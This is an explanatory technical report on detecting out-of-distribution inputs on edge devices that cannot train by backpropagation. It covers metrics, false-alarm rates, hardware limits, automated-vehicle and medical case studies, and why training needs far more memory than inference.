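# Out-of-distribution detection on resource-limited edge devices without on-device backpropagation

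## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what can an edge device do?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing when a machine-learning model in use receives an input unlike its training data. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution (ID). A network that sorts photographs of animals by species will return a species even for a photograph of a car. An OOD detector runs beside the network and flags such inputs so that people or other programs don't rely on the network's answer. An edge device is a computer located where the data is produced, such as a microcontroller with kilobytes of memory inside a sensor, or a vehicle computer with gigabytes.

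### New classes and degraded versions of known ones

For a classifier, an input is usually OOD if it belongs to none of the classifier's classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that compares about 40 detection methods on shared datasets, gives the example of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. An apple or a mountain is OOD for a network with those ten classes. Under the paper's more general definition, a source of data is OOD when nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training data have almost none. This definition also covers models without classes. For example, a sentence unrelated to films is OOD for a model that rates how positive a film review is.

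Fog, blur, noise or a failing sensor can make an input look strange without changing its class. *COOkeD* (2025) distinguishes this covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes but the classes stay the same, from semantic shift, in which the distribution of labels, $P(Y)$, changes because new classes appear. *TASTE* (2026) describes CIFAR-10-C, a standard test set for covariate shift, as applying 19 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images at five levels of severity. A blurry photo of a dog still belongs to the dog class, so the usual convention counts it as corrupted in-distribution data and treats a flag on it as a false alarm.

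### Why a classifier always gives an answer

A classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class it knows. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities always sum to one, whatever the input. If a network trained only on cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane and outputs logits of 8 for cat and 2 for dog, softmax gives cat a probability of 99.8%. That figure measures only how far the cat logit exceeds the dog logit, not whether the picture shows either animal.

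Training does little to prevent this, because it rewards only the features that distinguish the known classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had never required the network to separate dogs from cats, and its internal representations of the two overlapped so heavily that a distance-based detector did barely better than chance. Detectors can also make the opposite error and flag normal pictures. Many ordinary photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes, contain objects from several classes. The network's predictions for these photographs are uncertain, so a detector that treats uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliar input flags them by mistake.

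One approach is to train the network with an extra class for "anything else". Li, Lu and colleagues tried this with a network that learned keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra OOD class. The class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice. The approach helps to the extent that the designer can predict what the network will encounter, and nobody can predict everything that will appear on a public road.

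### Features, score and threshold

Most classifiers divide into a backbone and a head. The backbone is the large part of the network, and it turns an input into features, a list of numbers that summarizes the content. The head is the small last layer that turns those features into logits. A typical detector takes the features or the logits, computes from them a single number $s(x)$, the OOD score, and compares that number with a threshold $\lambda$. If a higher score means "more like the training data", the decision rule is

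$$G(x)=\begin{cases}\text{ID} & \text{if } s(x)\ge\lambda\\ \text{OOD} & \text{if } s(x)<\lambda\end{cases}$$

To set the threshold, an engineer commonly runs a held-out set of normal inputs through the network and chooses $\lambda$ so that 95% of them score at or above it. This method needs no OOD examples, which is convenient since nobody has a representative sample of them. Because the threshold is based only on normal inputs, it fixes the false-alarm rate on normal data but does not guarantee how many OOD inputs the detector will catch.

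Researchers mostly report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input gets a more ID-like score than a random OOD input. It is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for guessing. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed device uses only one, so FPR95, which is measured at a single threshold, is closer to what the device's user will experience. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. This definition treats ID as the positive class, as the first *OpenOOD* (2022) does. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and it can't be compared directly with *OpenOOD*'s.

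Near-OOD inputs, which belong to unknown classes that resemble the known ones, are harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, which come from a clearly different source. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use other photographs of objects as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD. On ImageNet, the oldest baseline, which takes the highest softmax probability as its score, reached an AUROC of 76.0% on near-OOD and 85.2% on far-OOD data. ASH, which trims the network's activations before scoring, reached 78.2% and 95.7%, a gain of about two points on near-OOD and ten on far-OOD.

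The near and far labels need careful interpretation, though. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets into near and far by how well detectors did on them, so the sorting itself partly produces the gap. With CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, the softmax baseline did slightly worse on far-OOD (77.8%) than on near-OOD (80.3%).

Detectors look worse when measured by FPR95 than by AUROC. Across 14 networks with ImageNet as the known data, Li, Lu and colleagues found an average FPR95 of over 60% for scores computed from logits, so most OOD inputs passed as normal. They conclude that a classifier trained only on ID data is fundamentally the wrong tool for detecting OOD inputs. The AUROC figures above suggest that such detectors are still useful in practice, more so for far-OOD inputs than near-OOD ones, but not reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

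When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and re-collected photographs of known classes to the ID side of the ImageNet test, most methods lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC, and the softmax baseline fell to 60.8%. The problem persists in recent work. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that its new method does about as well as comparable ones on this kind of test, and that a version of the 2023 method ASH does best.

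Flagging a corrupted input is less clearly a mistake than the convention implies. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is a mistake because a person would still recognize the dog, and because the flag discards an answer that may well be right. But in the same experiments, the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% on clean images to 54.4% on clean and altered images together. When a camera has mud on its lens, a warning not to trust the classifier's answer is often useful. Before comparing benchmark scores, a device maker has to decide whether the product should flag such inputs.

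### One and a half false alarms per second

A threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs sounds strict. A camera that records 30 frames per second turns it into

$$30 \times 0.05 = 1.5$$

false alarms every second, or 5,400 in an hour of entirely normal driving. Real OOD frames are rare, which makes each single alarm nearly worthless. Suppose one frame in a thousand is OOD and the detector catches 40% of those, in line with an FPR95 of 60%. Then fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine.

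Single-frame alarms therefore need filtering over time. One simple filter sounds the alarm only after five flagged frames in a row. This would produce a false alarm about once in 30 hours if errors in successive frames were independent, but neighboring frames show almost the same scene, so a shadow that trips the detector once will probably trip it again a thirtieth of a second later. The true rate is higher, and measuring it requires long recordings from the actual device.

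Filtering delays detection and makes it less sensitive. Five frames last a sixth of a second, in which a car at 100 km/h covers almost five meters. A detector that catches 40% of OOD frames would, again assuming independence, flag all five frames in a given OOD run only 1% of the time. Averaging the score over a short window is less strict than requiring an unbroken run, but it also gives up some speed and sensitivity to reduce false alarms.

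### Three tiers of edge hardware

"Edge device" covers machines that differ in memory by a factor of several hundred thousand, so it helps to fix three tiers.

Microcontrollers are single-chip computers used in sensors, wearables and appliances. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam et al., 2025) describes a typical one as having about 128 KB of working memory and 1 MB of flash storage, a clock speed of 20 to 200 MHz and a power draw in the milliwatts or below. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa et al., 2026), a survey of learning on such chips, includes a smaller one, a processor built into a motion sensor, which has 8 KB of memory and draws about one milliwatt.

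The most capable devices in this tier are improving quickly as chipmakers add neural processing units (NPUs), circuits that do little except run neural networks. The STM32N6 from STMicroelectronics has 4.2 MB of memory and an 800 MHz processor, and ST rates its NPU at 600 billion operations per second. At the average efficiency ST quotes, the NPU would draw about 0.2 watts at full speed. But Pereira Martins and Kobylinska (2026) point out in *Die NPU zieht in den Microcontroller* that no one can tell from a data sheet whether a particular model, together with its inputs, activations and the rest of the firmware, will fit the available memory, time and energy.

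Phones and small boards for robots and cameras form the middle tier and have gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA's Jetson boards are common in research, and the entry model in NVIDIA's current comparison has 8 GB. Vehicle computers are the upper tier. The developer kit for NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Thor has 64 GB and, according to NVIDIA (2025), a system power of 350 watts. The table gives speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second.

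| Tier | Example | Memory | Power | Peak speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microcontroller | Typical chip | 128 KB | Milliwatts | 20–200 MHz clock, no NPU |
| Microcontroller | STM32N6 | 4.2 MB | About 0.2 W (NPU alone) | 0.6 TOPS |
| Phone or board | Jetson Orin Nano Super | 8 GB | 7–25 W | 67 TOPS |
| Phone or board | Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 15–60 W | 275 TOPS |
| Vehicle computer | DRIVE AGX Thor kit | 64 GB | 350 W | 1,000 TOPS |

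The upper tiers overlap. NVIDIA's largest robot board, the Jetson AGX Thor, has 128 GB of memory, twice as much as the vehicle kit. Its advertised speed of 2,070 trillion operations per second is for 4-bit arithmetic that skips zeros, so it is not directly comparable with the vehicle kit's 8-bit figure.

### What "without on-device backpropagation" means

A forward pass runs an input through the network from the first layer to the last to produce the output. Each layer computes intermediate values, called activations, which a device that only needs the output can discard once later layers no longer need them. Backpropagation starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was, and works back layer by layer to compute how the loss changes with each weight. These rates of change form the gradient, which training uses to make many small adjustments to the weights. Backpropagation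 needs activations from the forward pass, so the device has to store them, and this is a large part of why memory limits training on small chips.

The phrase "without backpropagation" comes from *Secure On-Device Video OOD Detection Without Backpropagation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a system called SecDOOD. A cloud server does all the training, including backpropagation. The device runs a fixed backbone, encrypts some of the resulting features and uploads them. The server sends back parameters fitted to that device's data, which the device decrypts and installs before making its predictions.

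The restriction rules out computing gradients by differentiation on the device. That excludes training the whole network there, or even just the head, which is a single layer. It excludes federated learning in its usual form, in which many devices each train on their own data and share the resulting model updates. It also excludes a few detection scores that require a gradient for every input, even though computing them never changes a weight.

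The device can still use any method that doesn't require backpropagation. It can run as many forward passes as its battery and deadline allow, and it can use the differences in loss between them to estimate a gradient without a backward pass (zeroth-order optimization). It can store statistics, such as the average features of each class, and update them as data arrive. It can also adjust its threshold and install weights trained elsewhere. Some of these methods amount to learning; for example, Pavan and colleagues describe systems that learn a new spoken keyword by averaging the features of a handful of recordings.

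The restriction matters most on microcontrollers. Li, Cai and colleagues also list autonomous vehicles among the devices that lack the resources to train, but the case is weaker for vehicles. Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and a current vehicle computer has 64 GB, although the driving software takes priority in using it. On small chips, the usual alternative is to train only part of the network. In the survey by Pavan and colleagues, the most common design for learning once, after deployment, freezes the backbone and trains a small head by ordinary backpropagation. No system of this type built for a real application trains the full network on the device. A detector that avoids backpropagation therefore needs to offer an advantage mainly over training the last layer on the device.

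## What goes wrong in driving and medical diagnosis when unfamiliar inputs go unnoticed?

An OOD detector can prevent an accident only if the trouble begins with software failing to detect that an input is unfamiliar. Some failures in US records of automated-vehicle crashes and recalls fit this pattern at least partly. In others, the vehicle detected something unusual, or even stopped and requested help, but then did the wrong thing. Most of these records come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

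### When the vehicle did not notice

The closest case to a missed OOD alarm involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. Glare or dust can blind a camera, so Tesla added software to detect degraded camera vision when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal, in an investigation of whether that software fails to warn drivers. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or it gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

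A better detector could plausibly have helped here, but not every OOD detector would. Glare doesn't add a new class of object, so the usual benchmark convention counts a flag on a camera image degraded by glare as a false alarm. An engineer who chose a detector for its score under that convention might end up with one that misses these conditions. Improving the detector may also not be enough. By Tesla's own analysis, a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, and in July it asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

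Vehicles run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the object or how it responded to the detection. An unknown-object detector ought to catch a chain across a driveway, since it is thin, rare and easy to leave out of a list of classes. But Waymo doesn't separate the two causes, so we can't tell how many of the 16 collisions such a detector would have prevented.

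Construction zones caused a similar mixture of faults in 2026. In April, Waymo vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions. On May 18, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognize the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The vehicles misjudged the scene as a whole. Cones and closure signs are common objects, so a detector that looks only for unknown objects could easily have classified them all as familiar. Part of Waymo's fix is to reduce speed when the vehicle detects that it may be in a construction zone. An OOD alarm should likewise make the vehicle respond to a possible problem before it has identified the cause.

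### When the vehicle noticed and still went wrong

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that could do the same. An OOD detector would not have helped, because the vehicle had already detected the hazard but lacked the right rule for responding to it. Waymo's interim remedy uses weather-related controls and map changes to keep vehicles off higher-speed roads when and where flooding is more likely.

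Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a planning fault. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus loading children with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. Waymo's vehicles stopped or slowed down, but some set off again too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had programmed its vehicles not to impede buses, and an August 2025 change to how the software predicts other vehicles' behavior caused it to treat some of them as being in the bus's way. Waymo finished installing a fix on November 17, 2025.

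On January 12, 2026, a Waymo vehicle again passed a stopped school bus, in Austin, Texas, but for a different reason. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the vehicle was the first to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant incorrectly answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. No one was hurt. The vehicle had done what designers usually want after an alarm, which is to stop and refer the question to a person. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

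An older crash shows how an "unknown" label can make matters worse. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the vehicle's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, as "other" (its label for unknown objects) and as a bicycle. At every switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could no longer tell that she was moving. When it labeled objects "other", the software treated such objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the vehicle's path.

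At the first detection, the vehicle was more than 100 meters away and could have stopped in about 40 meters within the software's braking limits. The system recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then hold back braking for one second, because the company worried that false alarms would set off extreme maneuvers. At 43 mph, the vehicle traveled about 19 meters in that second. The safety driver, whom Uber expected to step in, had been looking down at a phone. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

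An OOD detector might well have helped with the Tesla crashes and some of Waymo's collisions with barriers, but it would not have helped with the flood or the early departures from school buses. In the Uber crash, the system had in effect flagged an unknown object and then treated it as less dangerous than a known one.

### How well can software find unknown objects on a road?

Road-anomaly benchmarks test whether software can mark, pixel by pixel, the objects in a street scene that belong to none of its known classes. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares methods on five widely used test sets. Two are from the Fishyscapes benchmark. Static has foreign objects pasted into ordinary street photographs, and Lost and Found has photographs of real obstacles on the road. Two more are from SegmentMeIfYouCan, and the fifth is RoadAnomaly.

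*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports results for VL-Anomaly, which extends an earlier method, Mask2Anomaly, using a model trained on both images and text. The results table includes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an unknown object, and AUPRC averages precision as the share of unknown-object pixels detected rises from few to all.

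| Fishyscapes test set | Measure | Mask2Anomaly | VL-Anomaly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | AUROC | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Lost and Found | AUROC | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Lost and Found | AUPRC | 46.0% | 69.5% |

On the anomaly part of SegmentMeIfYouCan, VL-Anomaly gained 6.4 points of AUPRC over Mask2Anomaly.

The AUROC figures look close to perfect while the AUPRC figures are lower, because unknown objects fill only a tiny part of most pictures. On Static, VL-Anomaly has an FPR95 of 2.3%, which in this field usually means the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged. In a picture of two million pixels, that is about 46,000 false flags, while an obstacle 50 pixels wide and 50 high covers only 2,500 pixels. Simple filtering will remove most of the false flags if they are scattered as single pixels, but if they clump together, the vehicle detects an obstacle that isn't there.

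Pixel-level scores also give little weight to thin objects. A detector could completely miss a chain across the road and lose almost nothing on AUROC, because the chain occupies so few pixels. A vehicle maker would learn more from measuring how many whole obstacles the detector finds in time for the vehicle to stop, and how many false obstacles it reports per hour of driving.

### What a vehicle should do after an alarm

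A vehicle that slows down too readily in unfamiliar scenes becomes unpleasant, and possibly dangerous, to ride in. Tesla's "phantom braking" illustrates the problem, although an OOD detector did not cause it. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) cites reports that 25,900 vehicles, out of a population of 695,000, slowed sharply for no visible reason while a driver-assistance system was on. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often on a sunny highway with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and NHTSA identified no collisions. It closed the investigation in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, though it did not rule out a defect. By then Tesla had changed the software and the complaints had almost stopped.

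Brief, unnecessary slowing therefore seems tolerable if it is rare and a driver can cancel it, but a complete stop can be dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted its explanations, so outsiders cannot tell whether an unfamiliar input played a part. Still, the crashes show that "stop when unsure" is not a safe rule on a freeway. Better default responses are to slow gradually, leave a longer gap and pull over where there is room, and to brake hard only for an obstacle that is actually in the vehicle's path.

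Handing over to a person also takes time. The Tesla alerts in NHTSA's investigation came too late for a driver to react. A robotaxi has no driver, so it must reach a safe state on its own before it can wait for a remote assistant. The Austin case suggests that the vehicle shouldn't treat the assistant's answer as final when its own sensor data strongly contradicts it.

Detectors can combine evidence from several frames so that a single odd one doesn't trigger the brakes. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a way to do this in a driving simulator. Their detector gives each new frame a strangeness score $\alpha$ and compares it with the scores $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n$ of $n$ normal frames that played no part in its training. The share of normal frames that are at least as strange is the frame's p-value:

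$$p = \frac{|\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha\}|}{n}$$

A p-value of 0.01 means that only 1% of normal frames looked this strange or stranger. To follow the evidence over $N$ frames, the method multiplies one factor per frame:

$$M_N = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon\, p_i^{\epsilon-1}, \qquad 0<\epsilon<1$$

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a frame with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies $M$ by 5, and a frame with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. Three frames in a row with p-values of 0.01 multiply $M$ by 125, while ordinary frames bring it back down. Cai and Koutsoukos average $M$ over all values of $\epsilon$ so they don't have to choose one.

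In one simulation, rain disturbed the camera images that an emergency braking system used to estimate its distance from an obstacle. The detector raised very few false alarms and reacted in less than a second. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 meters in a second, so that delay is acceptable for worsening rain but much too long when a person steps into the road. The underlying theory also assumes that p-values from normal driving are independent, but those from neighboring video frames are not.

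### Medical models in another hospital

Medical images vary with the scanner, the hospital's routines and the patients, and a model can fail on images from a new source even though they look ordinary to a doctor. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two US hospital systems. Its AUROC for pneumonia was 93% on new images from those two systems and about 82% on images from a third. Networks could also identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. Since pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at another, a network could score well partly by recognizing the hospital.

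That finding is somewhat encouraging for detection, because the images clearly carry traces of their origin. But Zech and colleagues trained their networks on labeled examples from each hospital, whereas an OOD detector has to recognize a new hospital without having seen any of its images. If it succeeds, it may flag every scan taken there, including the many that the diagnostic model would have read correctly. For a hospital-wide change like this, the better response is to test the model on a few hundred local cases before anyone uses it. Per-image alarms make more sense for occasional exceptions, such as a scan of the wrong body part, a blurred image or a disease that was not in the training data.

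*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a collection of medical-imaging benchmarks for OOD detection, found that detectors' results on natural images do not carry over to medical images. In one set of results, FPR95 ranged from just under 10% to almost 97%. The same detector could be below 10% on one dataset and above 70% on another. A manufacturer therefore has to test a detector on images from the device's own field, preferably including the kinds of unfamiliar input that users are likely to produce. For a skin-cancer app, these would include rashes, tattoos, photographs in poor light, and skin tones that were scarce in the training data.

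Rejecting inputs can burden patients, as Google found in Thailand when it tested software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports that the software rejected about a fifth of some 1,800 images because their quality was too low. Nurses often worked in rooms that were not dark enough for good photographs. Patients whose images were rejected could have to see a specialist on another day, even if their eyes were healthy. This check covered only image quality, but a full OOD detector involves the same trade-off. Rejecting poor images protects patients from wrong diagnoses, but rejecting too many defeats the purpose of screening in the clinic.

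The right response depends on how easily someone can get a better input. If the patient is still in the chair, the device should immediately prompt for another image and show what was wrong with the last one. If the second image also triggers the alarm, the case should go to a doctor without a machine diagnosis, since a diagnosis flagged as unreliable could still influence the doctor.

Wearable heart monitors need a milder first response because they check so many inputs. A monitor that checks its signal in ten-second segments makes 8,640 checks a day, so a threshold that accepts 95% of normal segments would produce 432 false alarms. Most unusual signals on the wrist come from movement or a loose strap, so the device can discard an isolated odd segment and measure again. If the signal stays unfamiliar for several minutes while the wearer is still, the device could reasonably alert the wearer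 and perhaps save a recording for a doctor to review. It shouldn't report "no problem found" for periods it could not read.

### When the check has to run on the device

The strongest reason to run the detector on the vehicle itself is that the vehicle can't wait for a server's reply before braking. For the same reason, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Demo Abstract*, ran every step from camera to emergency stop on board a small robot. Slower parts of the job can be done elsewhere. Waymo's vehicle in Austin had already stopped when it consulted a person in another state, and the company's flood remedy relies on weather information and maps that it can manage centrally. It makes sense for the vehicle to flag the unfamiliar object and make itself safe on its own, then use the network to help identify the object.

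Medical devices often can't rely on a network connection. In the Thai clinics, the eye-screening software ran on a remote server, and slow or interrupted internet service delayed patients. A portable ultrasound scanner in an ambulance or a heart monitor worn on a hike may have no connection. Even with a good connection, continuous uploading drains a wearable's battery.

Privacy is another, less decisive reason to run the detector on the device. Heart recordings and photographs of skin are sensitive, and a local detector can check them without sending them anywhere. But many health services already send patient data to outside servers under contract, so they usually have to decide whether the benefit justifies the transfer. The case for local detection is weakest inside a hospital. If a radiologist will read a scan several hours later, a server in the building can run a much larger detector,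 compare the scan with thousands of earlier ones and still finish in time. Only a quality check is worth doing immediately at the scanner, because repeating a scan becomes expensive once the patient has left.

### What regulators and standards ask

Vehicle regulators deal with unfamiliar inputs mainly through the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a manufacturer intends its system to drive. According to the NTSB's report on the Uber crash, US federal policy introduced the idea in 2016 and calls for a definition that includes speeds, road types, geographic area and environmental conditions. Defining these conditions does not ensure that the vehicle can recognize when it is outside them. Uber's software prevented autonomous driving outside its mapped routes, but the human operator had to judge whether the weather was acceptable.

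The international standard ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system can't handle the situation. Under the standard, manufacturers should search for unsafe scenarios that they don't yet know about. An OOD detector can support that work by collecting unfamiliar scenes from the road, but manufacturers choose the method. The industry's definition of level 4 automation, which applies to robotaxis and which the NTSB cites in the school-bus case, also requires the vehicle to manage failures and stop safely without a driver. NHTSA's Tesla investigation examines, after the fact, whether the system detected its degraded state and left the driver enough time to respond.

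The US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021. The principles include testing on data that represent the intended patients, monitoring models after release, and telling users clearly about a model's known limitations and "acceptable inputs". A manufacturer can meet the last of these with a sentence in the manual, but a detector on the device would check whether each image is an acceptable input, even if the user had never read the manual.

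## Why can most edge devices run a network but not fully train it?

Most edge devices can't train a network of useful size, mainly because training takes far more memory than inference. A device that could train its own network could adapt a detector to its own camera or user without relying on a server.

### Why training keeps what inference throws away

The difference already appears in a single linear layer, which multiplies a row of inputs $x$ by a table of weights $W$ and adds biases $b$:

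$$y = xW + b$$

By the time backpropagation reaches this layer, it has computed $g = \partial L/\partial y$, the rate at which the loss $L$ changes with each output. From $g$ it computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = x^{\top} g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = g\,W^{\top}$$

Each weight multiplies an input, so its gradient is that input $x$ times the output gradient $g$. With an input of 3 and an output gradient of 0.5, the weight's gradient is 1.5; with an input of 0, it is 0. The layer adds the bias to the output, so the bias gradient is $g$. The gradient for the previous layer, $gW^{\top}$, uses only $g$ and the weights.

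To update every layer's weights, the device has to keep each layer's input in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer. During inference, it can overwrite a layer's input $x$ as soon as it has computed the output $y$.

*TinyTL* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2020) points out that the same holds for convolutional and normalization layers. The functions between layers also affect how much memory training needs. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, needs only one stored bit per value for the backward pass, while a sigmoid needs the full 32-bit number.

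Training also needs memory for the gradients, one number per trained weight, and for the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Momentum, which smooths successive updates, adds another number per weight, and the popular optimizer Adam adds two. Training usually averages gradients over a batch of examples, and the memory for stored activations grows in proportion to the batch size, while the memory for weights stays the same.

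### A small example

Suppose a network has ten convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, with a ReLU after each. Each layer's input and output are both grids of 32 × 32 positions with 16 values per position. Each grid therefore has 16,384 values, which take up 64 KB as 32-bit numbers. With 3 × 3 filters, a layer has 2,304 weights and 16 biases, so the parameters of all ten layers take up about 91 KB. The table shows approximate peak memory in KB, with momentum as the optimizer.

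| | Inference | Full training, 1 image | Full training, batch of 8 | Biases only, 1 image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights and biases | 91 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Activations | 128 | 640 | 5,120 | 20 |
| Gradients in transit between layers | 0 | 128 | 1,024 | 128 |
| Parameter gradients and momentum | 0 | 181 | 181 | 1 |
| Total | 219 | 1,040 | 6,416 | 240 |

Inference keeps only the current layer's input and output in memory. Full training on one image keeps the inputs of ten layers and needs almost five times as much total memory as inference, and training on a batch of eight needs 29 times as much as inference. Training only the biases needs little more memory than inference because the device stores just the ReLU bits. With 8-bit numbers, inference would need about 55 KB, which fits easily in the 128 KB of a typical microcontroller.

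Engineers can reduce this memory use by accepting slower training. They can process the eight images one at a time, add up the gradients and update the weights once at the end, which brings the activations back down to 640 KB. They can also use checkpointing, where the device stores only some layers' activations and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. A network with 100 equal-sized layers then holds about 20 sets of activations instead of 100, but needs roughly one extra forward pass.

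### Measurements on real networks

*Enable Deep Learning on Mobile Devices* (Cai, Lin et al., 2021) reports that the activations of ResNet-50, a standard image network, take up 13.9 times as much memory as its parameters at a batch size of 16. In *NeuroFlux*, Saikumar and Varghese (2024) used Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, to test MobileNet, a network designed for phones. They found that training kept 830 MB of activations at a batch size of 256, while inference took less than 35 MB. The large batch explains much of the gap, since 830 MB divided by 256 is only about 3.2 MB per image. But training can be slower with small batches. VGG-19, a larger network, took over nine times as long to train with batches of 4 as with batches of 256.

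Published figures for training memory are hard to compare without their settings. *Breaking On-device Training Memory Wall* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gives about 8 GB for training MobileNetV2 at a batch size of 32, whereas the TinyTL paper gives close to 1 GB at a batch size of 16. Batch size accounts for only a factor of two in this roughly eightfold difference, and image resolution and software overhead may explain the rest.

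Reducing the number of parameters shrinks the memory needed for activations by a much smaller factor. One version of MobileNetV2 has 4.3 times fewer parameters than ResNet-50, but its activations are only 1.1 times smaller. *TrainDeeploy* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a layer's weights and trains a small add-on beside them. On a simulated low-power chip, LoRA cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of about 15 but the peak memory for activations and gradients by only about a fifth.

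TinyTL targets the activations directly by freezing the backbone's weights and training its biases, along with small side branches that work on shrunken copies of the activations. The table shows results for a network sized for phones, at a batch size of 8, after training on photographs of aircraft types.

| Part of the network trained | Training memory | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last layer | 31 MB | 44.9% |
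| Biases | 32 MB | 63.2% |
| Biases and side branches | 37 MB | 75.4% |
| Normalization layers and last layer | 192 MB | 68.1% |
| Whole network | 391 MB | 86.0% |

Aircraft types are hard to learn by training only the last layer, because they differ a lot from the general photographs used to train the backbone. On CIFAR-10, training only the last layer reached 85.9% accuracy, against 97.1% for training the whole network. The accuracy a device loses by training only the last layer therefore depends on how much its data differ from the original training data.

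### Obstacles other than memory

A forward pass multiplies each layer's inputs by its weights once. The backward pass adds two products of about the same size, the weight gradient $x^{\top}g$ and the input gradient $gW^{\top}$, so a full training step takes about three times the arithmetic of inference. In TrainDeeploy's test network, inference took 67 million operations and a training step took 201 million. Li, Cai and colleagues report a similar saving for SecDOOD, which avoids backpropagation. The number of training steps matters more than the factor of three. Going through 200 examples 40 times takes 8,000 training steps, which require as much arithmetic as 24,000 inferences.

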